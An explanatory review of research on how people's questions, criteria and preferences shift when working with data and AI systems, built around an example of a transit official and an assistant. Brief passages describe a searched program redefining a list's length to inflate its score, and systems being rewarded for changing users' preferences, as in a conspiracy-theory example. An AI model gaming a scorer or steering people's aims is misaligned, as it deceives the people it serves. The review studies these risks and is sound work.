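Mao and colleagues attribute the changes to data that were hard to interpret and to the biomedical scientists' wish to find the right question. They also report that data scientists tended to turn biomedical questions into prediction problems, because prediction methods are mature and easy to score. One biomedical scientist objected that these questions rarely have a clear outcome to predict, and wanted to know which treatments would help. So a question can change to suit the analyst's methods as well as the data.

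### Finding the client's question

For *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists who worked with clients in business, government or universities. The data scientists tried to settle which question to answer before they began the analysis. One of them said, "There's always a question under the question". When a client asked her for a single number, she would ask why they needed it and whether there was a bigger problem she could help with.

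Another analyst asked clients to lay out the tables they ideally wanted in their paper. The bus assistant could ask the official to do the same. If the official sketched a table with one column for the route and another for why older people avoid it, the missing data would be obvious before anyone ran a query.

These conversations may uncover what the client wanted all along, or they may persuade the client to want something else. One data scientist spoke of avoiding "just giving you what you want, which probably isn't correct". That could describe an analyst who skillfully tries to find the client's purpose, or one who has replaced it, much as Taylor's librarian redefined problems to match the search strategy. Kross and Guo did not interview any clients, so their study has only the data scientists' accounts of these conversations.

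Clients also sometimes learn about a limit too late to fix it. One data scientist joined a project after the clients had collected the data, and found that the experiment's design made it impossible to separate two possible causes. The clients had been excited about the biology, and on hearing this they "went through the full seven stages of grief in that one hour". An earlier conversation might have led them to change the experiment, but by then they could only change the questions they asked about the data.

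Reporting a limit can also be risky for the person who does it. One data scientist said she needed a good reputation before she could tell a client "I'm sorry, we can't do this", and that each refusal weakened that reputation. Seven of the ten described similar experiences. Another said that clients who disliked a result sometimes wanted a different data scientist. An AI assistant doesn't risk losing a job, but the official can replace it even more easily, by asking one assistant after another until one produces a list.

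### Reasons and causes

Interviews can reveal reasons that don't appear in the finished work. Without them, nobody would know that seven predictors were dropped for lack of data. But people reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and may blame the data rather than admit that the first results were dull. Liu, Althoff and Heer checked interviewees' accounts against the analysis code where they could, but some of it didn't preserve the full history.

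Fieldwork can also establish the order of events. At CarCorp, the teams turned to credit scores after the data scientists reported having too little information on dealers' decisions, which is good evidence that the report prompted the change. But the teams might have dropped the matching question even with enough data, because credit scores were simpler and everyone knew that dealers used them.

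These studies also did not have clients write down at the start what the answer was for and what would count as success, and then check the final question against that record. An experiment could do this by giving some analysts complete data and others the same data with a gap, then comparing how far each group's questions moved from what the client wrote. Even then, a client whose purpose had developed during the work might reasonably reject the original statement.

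### With an AI system in the loop

An early study of ordinary people using an AI assistant found some of the same responses. In *It's like a rubber duck that talks back* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), 15 spreadsheet users brought their own problems to Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot. After reading a reply, participants might reword the request but keep the same goal, or change the goal itself, which the researchers call a pivot.

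One participant was looking for an apartment and had a spreadsheet of candidates. Bing Chat recommended collecting some information that the spreadsheet lacked, so the participant had it draft a letter asking landlords for the missing details. A list of answerable questions tends to leave out the option of collecting more data. Doing so took little effort here, since the assistant wrote the letter and the landlords had the information.

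The study is less useful for judging how often people change their goals. A researcher typed every prompt, often after rewording it or adding context, and asked at each turn whether the participant wanted to follow up, ask something else about the problem or move to a new problem. People working alone might not have thought of moving on. The chatbot is also several generations out of date, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current systems.

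More recent studies look at an earlier stage, when people are still searching for data. Liu, Xia and colleagues found that participants often could not say what they needed until they had inspected candidate datasets. One participant, who was trying to improve a fraud detection model, had to compare new datasets with the model's existing data before knowing what would help. Another would make a chart before deciding whether to use a dataset, because they could not tell beforehand whether the result would be interesting.

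For *Rethinking Dataset Discovery with DataScout*, Lin, Chopra and colleagues (2025) watched eight people search for datasets. One was looking for tests of how well language models write code. After seeing that most of the datasets did not include the prompts given to the models, this person realised that the prompts were essential. The gap seems to have helped them state more exactly what they wanted, though the researchers had not recorded the person's requirements beforehand.

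DataScout, a search tool built by Lin, Chopra and colleagues, uses a language model to suggest new searches based on the datasets it has found. Each suggestion has to match some of those datasets, which keeps users from looking for data that the collection lacks. The twelve people who tried it used the suggestions both as feedback on their own searches and to learn what the collection held. But the suggestions can't lead users to a dataset outside the collection, even if it is the best one for the task.

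Another system, Pneuma-Seeker, keeps a written description of the table the user is looking for. According to *A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* (2025), the user can inspect this description and revise it based on the search results. If researchers saved every version, they could see when a requirement changed and which dataset the user had just looked at, without relying on anyone's memory.

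Liu, Xia and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which 36 people used an interface built on Pneuma-Seeker to answer questions about legal and environmental data. Many participants checked the system's work carefully. One recalculated a comparison by hand and found that the system had matched records by beach name, although different beaches can share a name. But participants paid less consistent attention to how complete the data were, how they were collected, and whether they suited the task. In the bus case, the official might confirm that the assistant had counted concession boardings correctly but never ask whether boardings are a good measure of fear.

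This may be partly because the researchers assigned the questions. Participants had no purpose of their own for the answers, so they had less reason than the official would to care whether the data suited a purpose, and no reason to change the question.

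## How first results change what people ask for

People also change a question after the data have answered it. Suppose the assistant returns its list of routes where concession boardings fell after incidents, and the official notices that every incident on the top route happened on board the bus. The safety budget pays for lighting and shelters at stops, which would not help with those incidents. The official had not asked to count only incidents at stops, because the issue had not come up before the list arrived. The records show where each incident happened, so the assistant can run the question again with that condition added.

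In this case the data were adequate, but the official's request was incomplete. A change like this is easier to defend than one forced by a missing field, because the official can point to what was wrong with the result. However, the assistant made the list from the data it had, so it can remind the official only of things those data happen to show. For example, it won't include a route that older people stopped using years ago.

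### Building a rough version first

Software developers have long disagreed about whether to write down everything a client needs before programming starts or to build a rough version, called a *prototype*, and let people react to it. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared the two approaches in a graduate course at the University of California, Los Angeles. Seven teams of two or three students had ten weeks to build the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams presented a written list of requirements in week three and a written design in week six. The other three wrote neither and demonstrated a prototype in week five.

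Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the averages. The researchers rated the finished programs themselves, from 0 to 10.

| Average per team | Prototype | Written specification |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |

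The four ratings total almost the same for both groups, 18.23 and 18.17, but the prototyping teams worked 44% fewer hours. One reason, Kwan and Berry suggest in *Specify First or Build First?*, is that a team writing a specification would welcome a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would add it only if there was time. Adding to a written list takes almost no effort, so people have little reason to ask which items they need.

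The prototyping teams also averaged more programming experience (53 months against 36) and more experience with Pascal, the language they used (18 months against 7), so some of the time they saved may reflect skill. The raters had reviewed each team's documents or prototype during the course, so they presumably knew which approach each team had taken.

The experiment's main weakness for studying how requests change is that it included no client with a purpose. The method of calculating costs came from a book by Boehm, and the teams had to design little more than the user interface and the file system. The results suggest that trying an early version leads to a program that is easier to use, but they can't show that anyone came to want something different.

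A written document can also work as a first version if it is concrete enough. Kwan and Berry describe a programmer, Lihua Ou, who had planned to spend two months on the requirements for a drawing program. Her customer, Berry, insisted that she write them as a user's manual and get them right. She wrote 11 versions in nearly five months, some with extensive revisions. Programming and testing then went so much faster than planned that she still finished within the original ten months. However, Berry had used earlier prototypes of the program, so he knew unusually well what he wanted.

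### A cheap test before an expensive search

Trying something small first is especially valuable when the full job takes a lot of time and computation. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for solutions to mathematical problems by having language models repeatedly rewrite a program. One search can take several days and thousands of calls to the models. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe access to it for three months. The mathematicians chose their own problems and ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each.

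An experiment needs three things from the user:

- a problem statement in ordinary language
- an initial program, usually a naive solution
- an evaluation function, which is code that scores every candidate program and that AlphaEvolve cannot change

An assistant drafts all three from a short description, and the user corrects them. The evaluation function is the most important part of the specification, because the search selects whatever scores highly.

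Bäuerle and colleagues call this work *intentmaking*, which they define as discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system. It alternates with *sensemaking*, in which the user interprets the results and works out what went wrong.

Before starting a long search, users could do a short test run, which ran the code once and showed them the scores and a picture of the result. Another model also checked for known ways of cheating the evaluation function. Participants relied heavily on this test. One said they "deliberately didn't spend too long" working out what they wanted, because it was easier to see what the assistant guessed and correct it. Even after testing, participants usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. According to one participant's record, they ran a series of short, slightly different searches before the ones that lasted for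 days.

Some omissions appeared only during a long search. One candidate program redefined the length of a list, which would raise its score under a scoring rule that relies on the program's own count. The mathematician had presumably never thought to rule that out.

Users also had to restate problems in a form that suited AlphaEvolve. The *kissing number* problem is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. Experts working with the developers found that AlphaEvolve did better when they asked for a search program with a time limit, and let the starting arrangement and the search method improve together, than when they made the natural request for the best arrangement of balls. The team then added this advice to the assistant's instructions so that later users would get it automatically.

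The experts changed their request to suit the system, much as the official changed the question to suit the data. But the experts' test of success stayed the same. Anyone can count the balls and check that they do not overlap, and a record is valid however the program found it. The official has no similar way to check whether older people are afraid of a route.

Another participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. The score did not show whether the search was getting closer to a better solution. The participant suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that in such problems "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A team member proposed giving partial credit with a large penalty for missed edges, so that complete solutions would still score highest. Partial credit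 is a proxy, and the participant's understanding of how it could mislead helped keep the original aim in the score.

The participants published several papers on what they found. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that revising the specification so often led to better mathematics than careful planning would have. The system's designers also ran the study, introduced participants to the system and answered their questions throughout. Participants faced no strict limits on computing, which made it easy to try things.

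The number of experiments is also a poor measure of how often the mathematicians' aims changed. Bäuerle and colleagues observe that users were learning about both the mathematical problem and the behaviour of AlphaEvolve. A mathematician who rewrites a penalty because the search has found a way around it has learned about the tool, but may still want the same thing as at the start. The study doesn't count such repairs separately from changes of aim, so it is good evidence that specifications needed a lot of repair but weaker evidence that people discovered new aims.

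### Standards that change during grading

People can also change the standards they use to judge results. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They observed it in people using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on a language model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria and drafts several checks for each. The user grades some of the outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

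Nine people who had built such applications used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The model had to pick out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. As participants graded more outputs, they redefined some of their criteria and added or removed others. One who started by grading found rules missing from the model's instructions. Another regretted choosing criteria first and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand. Several realised they needed to change earlier grades.

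People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of their criteria by grading. A check fitted to someone's first ten grades may enforce a standard that the person has since dropped. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

Shankar and colleagues recruited the nine participants through a Twitter post about the problem of validating automatic checks, and most kept the task the researchers supplied. The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether people's later criteria were better than their first ones.

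Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, designed a tool that makes use of these changes. It is for people writing instructions for a language model, in this case one that moderates online comments. It works in four steps:

1. The tool invents comments that the current instructions may not clearly cover, and shows what the model does with them.
2. If the user disagrees with a decision, they say why.
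3. The tool invents similar comments for the user to label.
4. It suggests a change to the instructions and shows the model's decisions before and after.

The tool saves every labelled comment in a test set, so the user can check later versions of the instructions against earlier decisions.

Sixteen people tried both this tool and a plain editor, in which they had to think up test comments themselves. They spent up to ten minutes with each, writing rules for a campus forum or a restaurant review site. After each session they labelled 20 real comments, and the researchers used F1 to measure how well the model's decisions matched those labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses comments it should flag or flags ones it shouldn't.

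| | Plain editor | Co-evolution tool |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions saved | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| Comments in the test set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Test comments that exposed a failure | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| Participants who put examples in their instructions | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Match with the participant's own labels (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Participants revised their instructions about equally often in both conditions, but with the tool they had seen more of the model's mistakes. The difference in F1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .024). However, the tool also suggested wording, so some of the improvement may have come from better drafting rather than from seeing more examples.

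Participants gave their labels only after the session, as in Li and colleagues' experiment on preferences. The higher score therefore shows that their instructions and standards ended up closer together, but not which of them had changed. Both probably did, since 12 participants rated the tool 6 or 7 out of 7 for clarifying their policy decisions, while 6 participants rated the plain editor that highly. Collecting labels before the session as well would have shown how much each person's standard had changed.

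### Showing what the criteria leave out

Invented examples can reveal a gap in someone's rules, but only if a language model happens to generate one that exposes it. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses real data to find gaps instead. Its system helps people choose between products based on customer reviews. A language model first drafts a list of criteria from the user's goal. The system then cuts the reviews into short passages, groups similar ones, and has the model judge which criterion, if any, covers each group. It displays the passages as dots on a map, with the uncovered ones in grey. The user can select a patch of grey dots, read what they are about, and turn the topic into a new criterion.

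In one case study, a procurement executive used CritLens to choose printers for people working from home. The first draft had 15 detailed criteria, including Wi-Fi stability, but they covered only 59.1% of the passages. The executive selected 158 uncovered passages and found that most were about printheads clogging, failing or being expensive to clean. After the executive added a criterion for this, the second-place printer moved into first. Thirteen rounds of changes raised coverage to 68.3%, and by then the order of the top three printers had stopped changing.

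The executive presumably never wanted a printer that clogs but had not thought to say so. The new criterion therefore seems to express the original intent more precisely, but the score behind it is less reliable. CritLens rates a printhead by averaging the overall star ratings of the reviews that mention it, so a customer who likes the printhead but gives the printer one star because of paper jams will lower the printhead score.

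In the second case study, a management professor looked for a hotel in Paris for a company's executive team. The professor deleted four criteria because no review mentioned them: distance to meetings, workspace in the room, meeting facilities and speed of check-in. Wu and colleagues describe such criteria as "hallucinated" because the language model had inferred them from the words "business trip". But distance to meetings matters on most business trips, and reviewers could not have known where this team's meetings would be.

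This deletion removes a probable need because the data do not cover it, which makes it close to a substitution. A map would supply the distances, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs one for decisions that depend on location. It would have been safer to keep the criterion and mark its score as lacking evidence, which CritLens can already do. In the bus case, an assistant that edited the official's criteria in the same way would delete fear first.

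Both case-study users had helped to design CritLens. In a separate test, eight students gave it an average of 4.13 out of 5 on one of the questions about discovering criteria, but they did not try another tool for comparison. They were less satisfied with the keywords on the map, and one student could "only guess" what the keywords meant.

### Training a model to offer useful options

A map of uncovered reviews leaves the user to do the exploring. Kim and colleagues trained language models to bring up possibilities during a conversation. In their model of unformed intent, a requirement joins the set the user can voice, *I*ₜ, once a response has asked about it or shown something that satisfies it. Their system, DiscoverLLM, arranges a simulated user's requirements in trees that run from general to specific, such as "an animal", then "a pet", then "a cat". The requirements that the next response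 can bring into view are

*R*(*I*ₜ) = {*v* : the parent of *v* is in *I*ₜ, and *v* is not}.

A user who only knows that they want "an animal" can therefore next discover that they want "a pet", but not yet "a cat". If the official's first requirement is "routes that feel unsafe", an assistant would need to bring up darkness before it could usefully ask about winter evenings.

Near misses can also help the simulated user discover a requirement. Each option in a response that is related but not quite right adds to a running score. When the score passes a randomly chosen threshold, the requirement moves from "undiscovered" to "emerging", and the simulated user can hint at it. Further near misses can make it "discovered". This models how people sometimes work out what they want by seeing options that don't suit them.

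During training, a response earned one point for each requirement it helped the user discover and lost up to one point for being too long. On creative writing, the best version of the Qwen model scored 45.2% on discovery, compared with 39.0% for the original model when it was only instructed to help users discover what they wanted. The final stories improved less. They satisfied 33.7% of the specific requirements, compared with 30.8% for the instructed model. On drawing, the best discovery score was only 48.9%, compared with 47.0% without training.

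The best model also mixed complete drafts with options and questions. The original model wrote a complete draft every time in 91% of all runs of three consecutive turns. A version that had only imitated good conversations overcorrected, offering options or asking questions every time in 43% of such runs. Developing one option can reveal more specific requirements, so a model that only offers options will miss some of them.

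Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, 84% and 80% differ by one person. People also spent less time with the trained model. Some said it had anticipated what they were thinking, and others found its options overwhelming. The ratings all came at the end of the session, so they do not show whether people still liked the piece, or thought of its ideas as their own, a week later.

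DiscoverLLM also assumes that people never drop a requirement once they have discovered it. The researchers checked this in the 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, though participants could have changed their minds without typing anything that showed it. That supports the assumption for writing tasks that took about 15 minutes and had no consequences, but the official will have months to reconsider and colleagues who may object.

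### Real changes and inconsistent judgments

Some apparent changes in standards may be noise. People often give different answers when they judge the same thing twice, even if nothing has changed their mind. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven research ideas in their own field in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six new ideas from an AI system and one idea, based on a published paper, that was the same both times. The researchers did not know it would return.

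The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher on average the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so despite the title, the average change is compatible with no drift. It is much clearer that individuals rated the idea inconsistently. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone had repeated their rating exactly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person saw the idea differently.

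Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an AI system that learns from someone's ratings will still suit them later. After the first round, they adjusted the system to match the researchers' ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but after subtracting the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the improvement did not last. However, the interval is wide enough to include a modest real improvement, because the correction relies on a single repeated idea for each person.

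What matters to people may change less than the scores they give particular cases. Each researcher also rated the ideas on eight qualities, including originality and clarity, and the influence of each quality on the overall rating did not change significantly between rounds. This doesn't prove that their priorities were stable, but it suggests that a designer should pay more attention when someone's reasons change than when one of their scores does.

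Zhang and colleagues recommend four controls for studies that rely on human ratings:

- Include some unchanged items in every round.
- Report how consistently people rate the same item.
- Collect ratings in several rounds, to see whether an improvement lasts.
- Allow for the time between ratings, the time of day and the other items people saw.

The studies of EvalGen, the co-evolution tool and CritLens did not include hidden repeats, so some of the changes they report could come from inconsistent judgments. Inconsistency is unlikely to explain all of them, because it can turn a thumbs up into a thumbs down but doesn't usually produce a new rule that the person can state and apply to other cases, as the executive did with printheads.

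The bus assistant could use the same test. A few weeks after the first list, it could show the official several new routes along with two of the original ones, with their figures unchanged, and ask which deserve the money. If the official again rejects the route where every incident happened on board, and gives the same reason, the assistant should add that condition to the question. If the official now accepts the route and cannot say why, the assistant should ask again before rewriting the question.

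## Telling a clearer question from a merely answerable one

Suppose an official asks about fear, learns that the city has no data on it, and picks the ridership analysis from the assistant's list. The official may have cared about ridership all along, or may still care about fear and have settled for what was available. Giving the same answer a second time wouldn't show which, because it may still be the best answer the data allow. The choice is evidence of what the official wants to know, but how strong it is depends on what else the official could have picked.

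### A stated goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues worked out this idea for robots in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer gives a robot a *reward function*, a rule that scores its behaviour, and the robot normally treats the rule as the full definition of what the designer wants. In their example, Alice expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Because she doesn't think about lava, the rule gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that follows the rule literally may drive into it.

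They propose that the robot treat the rule as an observation about Alice's goal, made with a particular setting in mind. Alice probably chose the rule because it worked well there. In simplified notation,

*P*(rule | goal) ∝ exp(β × *V*),

where *V* is how well the behaviour that the rule produces in the original setting serves the goal, and β is how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal, given the rule. A goal that penalises lava and a goal that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava. Alice's rule can't distinguish between them, so the robot should stay unsure.

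Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The original map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new ones were 5% lava. Their robot sampled goals that fitted the rule and planned a route that would do well even under the worst one. It avoided lava much better than a robot that took the rule literally, even when it had only raw measurements and no lava detector. It did less well when a classifier had already sorted every square into a familiar terrain type. An assistant that sorts every request into one of its existing question types could lose information in a similar way.

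The official's revised question resembles Alice's rule. The official wrote it when the data covered boardings and incidents but included no survey, so two different goals could lead to the same request. If the city later surveys older passengers, those goals would lead to different requests. An assistant that treats the revised question as the definition of success will keep counting boardings, but one that treats it as evidence of what the official wants has a reason to ask whether the official would now prefer the survey.

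Asking matters because the cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the method well would depend on asking the designer follow-up questions. They simulated the designer, using a simple model in which her errors are independent of one another. People who fit their questions to the available data all err in the same direction, so the model would need to change before it could apply to the official.

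### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

The same kind of inference goes wrong if the system is mistaken about the person's options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with a cheaper, larger pack will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

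Their robot assumes that the person chooses option *c* with probability

*P*(*c*) = exp(β × *r*(*c*)) ÷ Σ exp(β × *r*(*c*′)),

where *r* is how much the person values an option and the sum runs over every option the robot thinks they had. If the robot adds an attractive option that the person never had, the actual choice looks like a rejection of it.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of error on small grid maps, with 24 trials of each. They measured *regret*, or how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct set of options. In the table, "best option" means the best one in either the real set or the assumed set.

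| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. A few disastrous trials account for most of the average in the last row, and the worst had a regret of 24.7. Disasters happen when the person has only bad options and picks the least bad, which is also the worst of the options the robot assumes the person had. In one example, the robot inferred that the person wanted a long journey through as much lava as possible. The fourth row is milder because the options the robot assumes still include the ones the person actually rejected.

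Freedman and colleagues also proved that the error is harmless on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either set, and the robot must mistake set X for set Y as often as it mistakes Y for X. The gains and losses then cancel, as they do in the first two rows. Neither condition is likely to hold in the bus case. An official who cares about fear would probably have picked a survey if the menu had included one, and an assistant that doesn't account for missing options always errs in the same direction, by assuming the official had more options than they did.

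A small mistake of this kind can do real damage. In a separate trial, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected that route, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume a large set of options, because this makes the disasters in the last row less likely. That would be poor advice for an assistant that has just shown someone a menu. If it assumed a larger menu, it would also assume that the official turned down a survey, which is the mistake in the fourth row. The assistant doesn't need to guess, because it can save the menu along with the pick.

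A saved menu may still overstate the official's options. The official may have overlooked the last item on the list, just as the shopper didn't see the cheaper peanuts on the shelf, or may not know that the city can commission a survey. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot check the set of options with the person, which in the official's case would take one question.

### What a pick from a menu is worth

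An example with invented numbers shows how much the menu matters. Based on the first request, the assistant assigns a 0.7 probability to the official caring about feelings of safety and 0.3 to ridership. It offers a menu without a safety survey, and the official picks the ridership analysis.

| | Assistant wrongly assumes the menu had a survey | Assistant uses the true menu |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this pick if the official cares about safety | 0.05 | 0.5 |
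| Chance of this pick if the official cares about ridership | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Belief that the official cares about safety, after the pick | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. With the wrong menu, the belief is (0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.035 ÷ 0.305, or about 0.11. With the true menu, it is 0.35 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.56. The assistant with the wrong menu treats the pick as 18 times as likely from an official who cares about ridership, while the assistant with the true menu treats it as only 1.8 times as likely. If survey results arrive six months later, the assistant with the wrong menu will see little reason to mention them.

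The choice is still some evidence on the true menu, because an official who cares about safety might have chosen another item, such as incidents after dark. If the ridership analysis had been the only item, both kinds of official might have chosen it with the same probability, and the belief should have stayed at 0.7.

Repeated picks can mislead even an assistant that remembers the menu. If it treated three identical picks as independent evidence, its estimate of the probability that the official cares about safety would fall to 0.29. But someone who settled for boardings in March will probably settle for them again in April for the same reason, so the later picks add little evidence.

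### When there may be no earlier intent

The example assumes that the official cared about one thing or the other from the start. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that some aims become definite only through interaction. They define a *target* as the standard that at least partly determines what counts as success, and call its development during an exchange *target emergence*. They conclude that people will still have to take part in some tasks however capable AI becomes, because those tasks start without a complete target for AI to infer.

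They distinguish three forms, which might look like this in the bus case:

- **Revealed.** The official always had evening journeys in mind but hadn't managed to say so.
- **Refined.** The official had a general idea of "avoid" and now settles on "travel less often than two years ago".
- **Constituted.** The official set out to reduce fear and now thinks the budget should win back lost passengers.

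Inverse reward design works best when the exchange reveals a target the official already had. If the official began with only a general idea, the method can narrow the target only as far as that idea allows. It can't recover a standard that the exchange itself created, because there was no earlier standard to infer. Systems such as DiscoverLLM don't cover this last case either, since their simulated users discover requirements that researchers wrote beforehand.

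Fourati and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop, looks at the results, and realises that they want a warm neighbourhood café. One objection is that this person wanted the café all along. Fourati and colleagues accept that hidden preferences explain some cases where people discover what they want, but argue that they don't explain cases where the standard itself changes.

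A better objection is that a sufficiently good system could predict the change and produce the café immediately. Fourati and colleagues reply that the person might reject it, because they would not have made the comparisons that made it appealing. If the system persuaded them with an explanation, that explanation would be a shorter version of the interaction. This makes the theory rather hard to refute, since any successful shortcut counts as another kind of interaction. But the reply fits the case of the official, who would probably have objected to a list of lost passengers in answer to a question about fear.

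Their mathematics adds less. They write the next target as a function of the whole history of the exchange, which is general enough to describe almost any process. They also give a simple model in which the target flips at random between two values. With a 10% chance of a flip in each round, even an ideal system would have only a 12% chance of predicting all of the next 20 targets. But the flips don't depend on what the system shows the person, so the model demonstrates that random changes are hard to predict without showing that interaction creates aims.

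### Preferences that depend on how you ask

The idea has better support in psychology. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed experiments in which people's preferences changed with how they were asked. In one, gamblers at a Las Vegas casino chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About half chose the safer bet, but 87% of those people put a higher price on the other one.

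In another experiment, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

Slovic explains part of this by *compatibility*, the tendency to give more weight to information in the same units as the answer. Gamblers who name a price in money pay more attention to the money they could win. When some of the prizes were things like cinema passes, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%. If the assistant asks the official how large a fall in boardings should count, the official may therefore give boardings more weight than when choosing between two described routes.

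These results do not prove that people had no preference beforehand, since each method of asking might distort an existing one. Some economists also eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Preference Discovery* (2018) offers a rival theory, in which tastes exist but people have to learn them from experience. People may never learn some of their tastes, especially for rare or expensive things, because trying something new means giving up something else. An official who allocates a safety budget once every few years gets little practice. On either theory, the official's first request is a weak guide to what they would want after more thought.

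If preferences already exist, the assistant should try to disturb them as little as possible, but if people construct them, it can't avoid taking part in the construction. Slovic, quoting his earlier work with Gregory and Lichtenstein, says that people who design surveys about environmental values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". He also describes the philosopher MacLean's argument that a doctor who explains a patient's options helps to construct the patient's preferences, and should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that explains a data limitation is in a similar position.

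### When the system benefits from a change of aim

An architect can have interests of their own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a system's actions can change the preferences that people use to judge it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He dislikes the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who awards 100 points for each one after that. Over three or more rounds, the system scores highest by always showing them to him.

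The bus assistant could have a similar incentive. Every question about fear gets a disappointing reply and probably a poor rating, but once the official cares about boardings instead, the assistant can answer every time. Training on ratings could therefore reward the assistant for encouraging that change, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Holding the system to the person's original preferences is not safe either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user approves of at the start and then reinforces the unhealthy thinking the user arrived with. Similarly, an assistant that always returned the official to the first question would hinder an official who had good reason to change it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and all of them either allowed undesirable influence or were so cautious that doing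 nothing was often the only acceptable action.

One of the cautious rules they propose is still useful here. It accepts a system's behaviour only if every version of the person it could produce would rate it at least as highly as having no system. A list of boardings presented as a map of fear would probably fail, because an official who still cares about fear would be better off without it. The same list might pass if the assistant labelled it honestly and explained how to commission a survey.

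Carroll and colleagues also point out that the mathematics may not identify which influence is good. If you replace the conspiracy theories with something wholesome and keep every number the same, turning Bob into an enthusiast can look like a benefit. By the same reasoning, telling clarification from substitution would require looking at why the official's preferences changed, as well as how.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing. They consider influence unavoidable and propose limits on it instead, three of which apply fairly directly to the official:

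- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person does not wish that the exchange had gone some other way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences do not move too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline, such as a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system does not add to factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.

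Reflective endorsement is a weak test by itself, because a thoroughly persuaded official would pass it. Bounded influence depends on the baseline chosen. A human analyst explaining the same gap seems a fair comparison, although analysts also redirect their clients, as the car-finance project showed. Epistemic integrity is the easiest to apply, since it rules out leaving the official with the belief that boardings measure fear, but it doesn't rule out steering someone with a selective list of true statements. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the thresholds or the methods of measurement, and they report no experiment.

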